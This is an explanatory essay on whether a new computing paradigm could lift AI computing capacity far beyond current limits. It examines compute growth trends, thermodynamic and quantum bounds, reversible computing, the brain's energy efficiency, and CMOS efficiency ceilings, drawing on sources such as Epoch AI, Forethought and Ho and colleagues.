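# Could a new computing paradigm raise AI's computing capacity far beyond current limits?

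## What computing capacity is and what would count as a paradigm shift

Computing capacity is the number of arithmetic operations that an AI system can use in a given time. It depends on chips, the memory and wiring around them, electricity, and what the owner can afford. Developers have made AI models more capable largely by training them with more computation. According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard, which the research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. How capable AI can become therefore depends partly on how much further computing capacity can grow.

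One of two competing claims is that hardware will soon cap machine intelligence. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that computation is a physical process, that fetching data takes more and more time and energy relative to the arithmetic done on it, and that the industry has one or two years of scaling left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine as capable as a person at most tasks.) Dettmers knows the hardware well, having developed widely used methods for running models with fewer bits per number.

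The opposing claim is that a breakthrough in hardware or architecture will lift the cap. One reader commented on Dettmers's essay that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, may have reached their limits, but that Dettmers had ignored analogue approaches such as the memristor, a component that stores a number as an electrical resistance. A blog comment is not an authoritative source, but this one makes the usual argument, which accepts the limit and names a technology it doesn't apply to. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers of how AI might develop beyond human level. They warn that slow memory and slow links between chips could bring diminishing returns unless new hardware paradigms or new kinds of link arrive.

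### Operations, energy and data

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second, and FLOP/J the number per joule of energy. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, designed to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Analysts often measure other chips against one Nvidia accelerator, the H100, and give the result in "H100 equivalents".

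A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Common formats use 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8 and FP4). With fewer bits, the same silicon can do more operations per second and has less data to move, but loses some accuracy. A chip can therefore look twice as fast because its maker quotes 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bit width.

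AI models mostly multiply matrices, and moving the data for this matters a great deal. For example, a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. To process one token (a word or part of a word), the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes 200 million FLOP. It also has to fetch all the weights from memory, which is 100 megabytes at 8-bit precision, so it does only two operations for each byte it fetches.

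Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers bytes to the arithmetic units. If a chip could do 500 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time on this layer. Operators avoid this by processing many tokens together, so that each weight can be used for all of them once it arrives. About 250 tokens at a time would keep this hypothetical chip busy. The same problem occurs one level up, in the interconnect, which is the wires or optical links that carry data within a chip and between chips.

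This is the core of Dettmers's case. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on one chip, but memory could not keep it supplied. Memory also accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dan Fu, who leads the low-level chip software team at the cloud company Together AI, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. According to a summary of his argument in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the operations their chips could theoretically perform, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu sees the unused share as room for improvement that needs no new kind of hardware.

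Peak operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Effective compute is computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles even though the hardware hasn't changed.

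### Building more and building differently

Two simple identities describe where capacity comes from:

- capacity in FLOP/s = power supplied (joules per second) × operations per joule
- capacity in FLOP/s = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar

Money and electrical power each limit peak capacity, and a real system uses some fraction of that peak. Both limits apply at once, so an owner with plenty of money but no grid connection can't use the money to gain computing capacity.

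The world's stock of AI chips gives a rough check on the energy identity. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the stock at the start of 2026 exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the whole stock could do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, which works out to about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts today's level at 10¹³ FLOP/J, about seven times as high. Lower precision and newer chips could account for much of the gap, but forecasts that start from these two figures would differ by the same factor even if they assumed identical improvements in efficiency.

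The computing capacity bought in a given period equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the capacity each dollar buys. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips and that the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by bit width). That works out to a little over 5 million H100 equivalents.

The left-hand factor in each identity grows when people build more power stations and chip factories or spend more money, while the right-hand factor grows when they improve the technology. A company that buys ten times as many of the same chips, and the electricity to run them, has ten times the capacity without any new technology. Forethought estimates that chip production could expand by about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) using energy captured on Earth. Capacity could therefore keep growing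 after chip efficiency reaches its limit, and a large rise in capacity is not in itself evidence of a breakthrough.

Two trends raised the right-hand factors for decades. The first is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubles about every two years. By some measures this trend has already stalled, according to the magazine Asterisk. The second is Dennard scaling, the rule that a smaller transistor needs proportionally less voltage and current, so a chip can hold more of them without running hotter. It broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower voltage in step with transistor size. Since then, shrinking transistors has saved less energy than the rule predicts.

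### Kinds of shift and kinds of limit

A paradigm shift changes the physical process used to compute, the organisation of the machine, or the basic design of the AI model. Smaller transistors, faster memory of the same type and a move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers are refinements, not paradigm shifts, however much capacity they add.

A new physical process would replace CMOS, the silicon transistor technology in nearly all of today's digital chips, for some operations. Beams of light might multiply numbers, or electric currents might add them by flowing into the same wire. The main hope is to get more operations per joule. A new organisation can keep the transistors but arrange them differently, for instance by doing arithmetic inside the memory so that the weights don't have to be moved. This aims to reduce both the idle time in the example above and the energy used to move data. A new model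 design can raise effective compute without changing the hardware. If a successor to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reached the same performance with a tenth of the operations, effective compute would rise tenfold while the data centre's FLOP/s stayed the same.

These changes can depend on one another. Networks of spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, gain little from ordinary GPUs and need chips designed for them. Genewein and colleagues list this combination, along with analogue computing, among the shifts that might save large amounts of energy or data. They distinguish a shift from an "evolution" of the present paradigm, which includes any topic that a large research community already works on with frontier-scale models. This distinction is sensible for forecasting but awkward for judging later whether a shift has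 occurred, since an idea would stop being a shift once enough people took it up. Genewein and colleagues also call true shifts nearly impossible to predict, which gives no more reason to count on a breakthrough than to rule one out.

"Limit" is just as slippery. It can mean the best product on sale today, the best that today's technology could reach with further refinement, or the best that physics permits. Forethought's figures show how far apart these lie:

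| Meaning of "limit" | Operations per joule | Headroom over today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's products | about 10¹³ | none |
| Today's technology, fully refined | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 200-fold |
| Physics, for ordinary irreversible computing | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 3 million-fold |

The bottom row rests on the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release to erase one bit of information. The middle row is the most contested because engineers disagree about whether GPUs are still improving meaningfully. Evidence that next year's accelerators will barely beat this year's has no bearing on the factor of 200. An engineer also can't infer from the factor of three million whether anyone can build a machine that comes near it.

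### How fast capacity already grows

Effective compute is already growing quickly, so the size of a breakthrough should be compared with that trend. Genewein and colleagues split the growth into three yearly factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. They note that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be well above or below their figure.

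The hardware factor agrees with newer data. Epoch AI finds that the performance an average dollar buys rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. These figures use peak performance from specification sheets, so they leave out the memory problem.

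Investment fits less well. Epoch AI also gives a factor of 2.5, but for the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which already includes the improvement of the chips. Dividing by 1.49 to remove that improvement gives growth in spending of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates also put average growth in spending below 2.5-fold a year. In constant dollars, spending on AI chips rose from $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $38.5 billion a year later and $60.1 billion a year after that, a 2.5-fold increase in the first year and a 1.6-fold increase in the second. Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies, which covers much besides AI chips, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). That is about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in the computing power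 sold, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the market as a whole. According to Epoch AI, their cost grows by a factor of 3.5 each year and their computation by a factor of five.

Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, it restricted the data to open models, which sets aside the effects of competition, and removed the fall in hardware prices. That left a drop of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on language models, lists that result alongside Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for training halves about every eight months and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario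 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The numbers are close, but Gundlach's measures the price of running a model, while Epoch AI's measures the computation needed to train one.

With a threefold gain from algorithms each year, effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year based on the market-wide figures and about 15-fold based on the figures for the largest training runs. Tenfold is a fair round number between them.

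Suppose a company began selling, tomorrow and in any quantity, a chip that did 1,000 times as many usable operations per dollar. The number of years of ordinary progress this would equal is log 1,000 divided by the log of the factor by which usable operations per dollar normally grow each year.

| Trend for comparison | Yearly factor | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.5 | 17 |
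| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with no growth in investment | 4 | 5 |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5 | 4.3 |
| Hardware, investment and algorithms together | 10 | 3 |

The factor of 4 is 1.5 × 3, which Genewein and colleagues cautiously rounded down for readers who doubt that spending can keep rising. The same chip thus equals 17 years of progress on the hardware trend, which would make it a revolution, but three years on the combined trend. If the combined trend held, the field would have reached the same level of effective compute three years later without the chip.

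"Far beyond current limits" therefore needs a baseline and a date. Suppose the new chip reaches the market in 2040 instead of tomorrow, still with 1,000 times the performance per dollar of 2026 chips. If ordinary chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, they would by then be some 290 times better than in 2026, and the new chip would be about 3.4 times better than them. If ordinary chips stopped improving in 2027, the new chip would be nearly 670 times better.

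## What the laws of physics allow

Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J comes from a well-established law of physics and a rough guess about arithmetic. The guess could be wrong by a factor of 30 in one direction and by far more in the other. The calculation also leaves out reliability, speed and the movement of data.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer stores a bit in a physical object, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing the bit sets the object to 0, whatever it held before. The object then has one possible state instead of two, which halves the number of microscopic arrangements available to it. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), so halving W lowers the entropy by k ln 2.

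Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and they gain it as heat. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the right-hand side is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Experimenters confirmed it in 2012, as Markov notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), a review in *Nature*.

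Real machines use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the limit. The gap is smaller for AI chips. At 10¹³ FLOP/J, one operation takes 10⁻¹³ joules, which is enough for about 35 million bit erasures at the limit. Each operation handles many bits, so the gap per bit is smaller still.

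Cooling the chip doesn't avoid the limit. At 4 kelvin an erasure could release 75 times less heat than at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one needs 74 joules of work for each joule it removes. The minimum total energy per erasure is therefore still kT ln 2, with T at room temperature.

### From erasures to operations

In Forethought's conversion, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above 10¹³.

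Ten erasures is too few for an ordinary multiplier, which is built from logic gates, most of which combine two bits into one. To multiply two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method, the circuit forms 64 one-bit products and sums them with 56 small adders, which takes about 300 gates in all. Each gate that combines two bits into one erases about one bit per operation. At 300 erasures per multiplication, the ceiling drops to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. This count is rough because a floating-point multiplier is smaller, since some of the 8 bits hold the exponent, but needs extra circuitry for rounding and for lining numbers up before adding them.

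Ten erasures per operation is also far too many if the machine can avoid erasing its intermediate results. Take the layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs from the previous section. Its 100 million weights stay in memory for the next token, so the machine only has to erase the 10,000 inputs, which take up 80,000 bits at 8-bit precision. The layer performs 200 million operations on them, or 2,500 for each bit erased. Forethought's figure therefore describes an unusual machine that erases few bits within each operation but still erases its intermediate results between operations. The figure is defensible as a rough estimate between the two extremes, but the laws of physics don't require it.

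Reliability also requires energy. Thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, that probability is one half, and the bit is random. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt (1 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), it is about 10⁻¹⁷. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on AI hardware and the brain, takes the energy needed for a reliable bit to be about 1 eV, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

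The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objects, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, that a machine has to supply this energy but can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 must end up as heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replies that any conventional computer dissipates the whole amount. Both are right, because the factor of 50 applies to circuits that discard each bit's energy when they switch, as today's do, but not to every machine that physics permits.

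Erasing information faster also takes more energy. A machine reaches the Landauer limit only if it erases infinitely slowly, and for slow erasures the excess heat grows roughly in proportion to the speed. Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory*, call bounds of this kind impractical for AI training because they put no limit on how long the training takes.

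Training also writes to memory constantly, and a memory that keeps its contents for long needs high energy barriers. Chen and colleagues give typical barriers of 10⁻¹⁴ joules for memories that store charge or electric polarisation and up to 10⁻¹² joules for memories that store a number as a resistance. A conventional memory loses about that much energy at each update, which is between 3.5 million and 350 million times the Landauer limit. Chen and colleagues propose lowering the barriers early in training, when the weights still change a lot and a stray flip does little harm, and raising them as the weights settle. For a model with 10¹⁵ weights, about as many as the brain has synapses, they estimate that this could cut the energy of training by six to seven orders of magnitude, to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ joules. They assume 10²⁸ operations, so this equals 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/J, which is close to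 Forethought's ceiling. The energy estimate is a theoretical minimum that no device should be expected to achieve.

The table applies these corrections to Forethought's calculation. Only the first row is Forethought's own.

| Erasures per operation | Energy per erasure | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Gain over today's 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million-fold |
| 300 | kT ln 2 | 10¹⁸ | 100,000-fold |
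| 10 | 1 eV | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 60,000-fold |
| 300 | 1 eV | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000-fold |
| 300 | 1 eV, and as much again for wires | 10¹⁶ | 1,000-fold |

The last row doubles the energy of the logic to account for moving data. Markov estimated in 2014 that wires and repeaters, the amplifiers that refresh a signal along a long wire, use 30% to 60% of a conventional chip's energy. Doubling is a reasonable allowance for movement within the chip, but it leaves out moving data to and from separate memory chips, which matters most in Dettmers's argument.

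Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. In DaemonicSigil's example, a full hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Dettmers's argument that data movement will stop progress rests on the wires and memories that engineers know how to make, not on a law of nature. A thousandfold gain is about five times the gain Forethought expects from fully refining today's transistor technology.

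### Computing without erasing

By Landauer's argument, a logical operation must release heat only when several different inputs lead to the same output. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output and no information is lost. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs. An output of 0 isn't enough to identify which of the three produced it, and the missing information has to leave as heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that John von Neumann was therefore wrong to suppose, in the 1950s, that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat.

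The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation with reversible operations alone. One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. The gate is reversible because the first two bits are preserved. If the third input starts at 0, the third output equals the AND of the first two. Other input settings produce NOT or copy a bit, and AND, NOT and copying are enough to build any digital circuit.

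Such a circuit fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would produce the heat it was meant to avoid. Instead, the machine can compute the answer, copy it into blank memory and then run the whole computation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value without an erasure. The machine draws energy from a store, puts it into the gate and recovers it afterwards. If the machine also works slowly enough, the heat per operation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the ceilings in the table don't apply.

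According to *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020), notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, considered the hardware the hard part of reversible computing. He thought the extra steps needed to run computations backwards added only modest overhead. A reversible computer can't spend energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step, as an ordinary one can, so its design has to account for every physical detail that could affect the result. A reversible device that multiplied matrices could handle only matrices whose effect it can undo, but Christiano considered one family of these, the unitary matrices, just as useful for deep learning as matrices in general.

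No design can entirely avoid dissipating energy to correct errors. A reversible machine doesn't remove noise at each step, so mistakes accumulate until it corrects them, and disposing of each wrong bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Lloyd therefore concludes that every actual computer will dissipate some energy, though computation doesn't require it in principle. Cannell thinks the penalties in size, speed and sensitivity to noise are enormous. Markov mentions superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that dissipated less than the Landauer limit, but he calls them highly exotic and apparently unable to scale.

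Little money has gone into finding out who is right. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. The absence of a practical reversible computer is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than it would be after a large and sustained effort, though it is not evidence that such an effort would succeed.

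### The outer bounds

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a machine turns into heat. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a machine can work given the energy it contains, whether or not it loses any. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

Δt = πħ/2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a move, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates makes each of them slower and leaves the total the same, so no arrangement of parallel processors gets round this bound.

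Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of mc²/h bits per second for a machine of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is 2πħ. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. The Margolus-Levitin formula gives a figure exactly four times as large when all the mass counts as energy. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's derivation for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the later theorem is the one to use.

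Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits information. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

For one kilogram of matter in one litre, this comes to about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Lloyd combined such results to calculate the limits of what he calls the ultimate laptop, a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. With all its mass available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimates its memory at 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound, based on the entropy light could carry in that volume. The memory would be a plasma at over 500 million kelvin. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts to remove the errors,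 about the output of the sun.

Lloyd also describes a less extreme version made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus and about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. That machine would reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second, roughly 10²⁵ times an H100. But reading 10²³ bits from it through a link that carries 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years. He warns that designers may never reach any of these limits.

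Markov considers these physical limits too loose to constrain practical computers, and the forecasts derived from them support his view. Lloyd's analysis would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 more years, and a similar analysis by another physicist would allow 600. In 2014, the semiconductor industry's roadmap allowed 10 to 20 years.

The tightest fundamental limit that Markov found concerns distance. Signals can't travel faster than light, and processors take up room, so as a machine grows, its processors eventually have to wait for messages to cross it. David Fisher showed in 1988 that a calculation that takes T steps on one processor still takes a number of steps proportional to at least the cube root of T on a flat surface, however many processors are used. In three dimensions it is the fourth root. Leaving constants aside, a calculation of a trillion steps needs at least 10,000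 steps on a flat chip of unlimited size and 1,000 in a solid one. Stacking chips therefore lowers this minimum but doesn't remove it. Fisher's result limits how soon a single calculation can finish. It has little bearing on how many separate calculations a data centre can run at once, which is a large part of AI's computing capacity.

A limit can also fail because engineers find a way around its assumptions. By the standard formula for the sharpness of a lens, the 193-nanometre light used in chip-making shouldn't print features much below 70 nanometres. Engineers used it to make the 22-nanometre and later the 14-nanometre generation of chips by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Expert roadmaps have also overestimated progress. One predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

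### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is a working machine that runs on about 20 watts, so it is better evidence of what can be built than a hypothetical computer made of plasma. Comparing it with chips requires estimating its computation in FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

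A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. This is only five times Forethought's figure for today's chips, and about 33 times the average for the world's stock estimated in the previous section. The plausible range runs from 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, which today's chips already exceed, to 5 × 10¹⁵, which is 500 times their level. The brain proves that matter can support human-level thought on very little power, but on Carlsmith's numbers it offers no support for a further millionfold gain in operations per joule.

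Even the smaller claim needs care, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough for a digital computer to match the brain's performance and didn't measure operations inside the brain. He also assumed that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by kT ln 2 at body temperature gives at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each useful operation, matching it can't require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A brain that computed reversibly could do more, but Christiano thinks this extremely unlikely. He would bet that the brain spends at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, on the equivalent of one FLOP. In Open Philanthropy's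 *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, finds it reasonable to presume that evolution has highly optimised the energy use of an organ that needs so much energy, but adds that "we are basically clueless" about how it computes.

Cannell makes a much stronger claim, that the brain is close to the best that a 10-watt computer can do. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. In Cannell's view a synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores a weight, multiplies an incoming signal by it and updates it, all in analogue form. Analogue precision requires many charge carriers, because with only a few the random variation would be too large. He estimates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication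 takes about 6,000 eV.

DaemonicSigil replies that no law requires analogue arithmetic, and that the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase both inputs. Another critic attacked the claim on biological grounds, in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a public offer to pay for reviews of his technical case. A single spike involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and thousands of ions crossing membranes, and the cell must use energy to pump them all back. This critic couldn't see how such a process could come within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that the energy use is reasonable once you count everything a synapse does, and the critic replied that this still doesn't explain why the job needs so many molecules.

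Much of the disagreement is about which limit to use. Cannell's 6,000 eV corresponds to about 10¹⁵ multiplications per joule. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain falls short of that by a factor of 20. It falls short of Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ by a factor of 600,000, close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. Cannell conceded in the exchange that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", and he accepts that reversible machines could eventually do better. With that qualification, his claim is about engineering, and a thermodynamic argument can neither prove nor disprove it. The biological objection still applies, because the brain isn't reversible either.

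One commenter on the prize doubted that efficiency matters much, arguing that if a machine as capable as a person used 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would still cost less per hour than the local minimum wage. Cannell pointed out that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for 250 million such machines. Both calculations are sound. Efficiency far below the brain's wouldn't prevent people from building human-level AI, but it would limit how much of it the world could run until people built more power stations.

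None of these calculations includes a design for a machine or a date for building one. Even the most conservative ceiling in the table allows 1,000 times today's operations per joule, so thermodynamics is no reason to expect hardware to stop improving soon. Predicting either that it will stop or that someone will build the better machine requires an argument about engineering or money.

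## How much further today's chips can go

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips could become with today's basic technology by working out the least energy each part of a chip could use. It puts the ceiling at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100.

### Where a chip's energy goes

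A digital chip uses energy in three main ways. Each transistor uses some when it switches, and so does each wire that carries the result, because the chip charges the wire up to the supply voltage and then drains it again. Transistors that are off also leak a little current all the time. Older transistors leaked so much that 80 billion of them, the number in an H100, would waste 520 watts, but newer designs have cut this to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore ignore leakage, which leaves two terms:

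energy per operation = N × Q + N × L × C × V²

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| N, transistors switched and wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Q, energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| L, length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| C, capacitance of the wire (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 2 |
| V, supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The low value of N comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch in any one operation. The high value allows for control circuitry, which takes up much of a real chip. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many per operation as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The range for Q is one to two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability.

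The wires' energy use is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut it 36-fold. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at room temperature it takes at least 0.06 volts to change its current tenfold, so the "on" current would be only about four times the "off" current. Ho and colleagues consider this unrealistic for complex circuits. One study they cite found that total energy is lowest at about 0.2 volts, because below that leakage adds more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, so Ho and colleagues' figure of 0.1 volts is generous.

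With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' figure is half as high because they drew the quantities at random many times and averaged the results. In such draws, the energy use of either the transistors or the wires often turns out high, and one high value is enough to lower efficiency.

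The published range for the wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, appears to have been calculated without squaring the voltage. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The main estimate doesn't seem to have this error, since the formula without the square couldn't produce an average as high as 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues therefore put the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that it ends before reaching about 200 times.

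The model covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. For current hardware, Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip, and 5 for reading one bit from separate memory chips. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation. At the ceiling, reading one 4-bit weight with today's memory would take as much energy as 94,000 operations, so the chip would have to use each weight it read for 47,000 tokens before the arithmetic took as much energy as the reading. The ceiling therefore applies to arithmetic, and a whole AI system could reach it only if memory also improved enormously.

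### The headroom in 2026

The factor of 200 depends on a conversion between precisions. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To compare this with a 4-bit ceiling, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the number of one-bit products does in schoolbook multiplication. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's level. Without the conversion, the factor would be over 3,000, mostly because it would compare 4-bit operations with 16-bit ones.

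The same calculation works for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 accelerator. NVIDIA lists its speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. (The widely advertised 50 × 10¹⁵ is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.) The chip's power is less certain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weak source, gives 2.3 kilowatts at the highest setting and 1.8 at a more economical one. Both are compatible with NVIDIA's claim that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of the chips, which allows 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of everything else. At 2.3 kilowatts, the figures are:

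| Precision | Rubin (operations per joule) | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310-fold |

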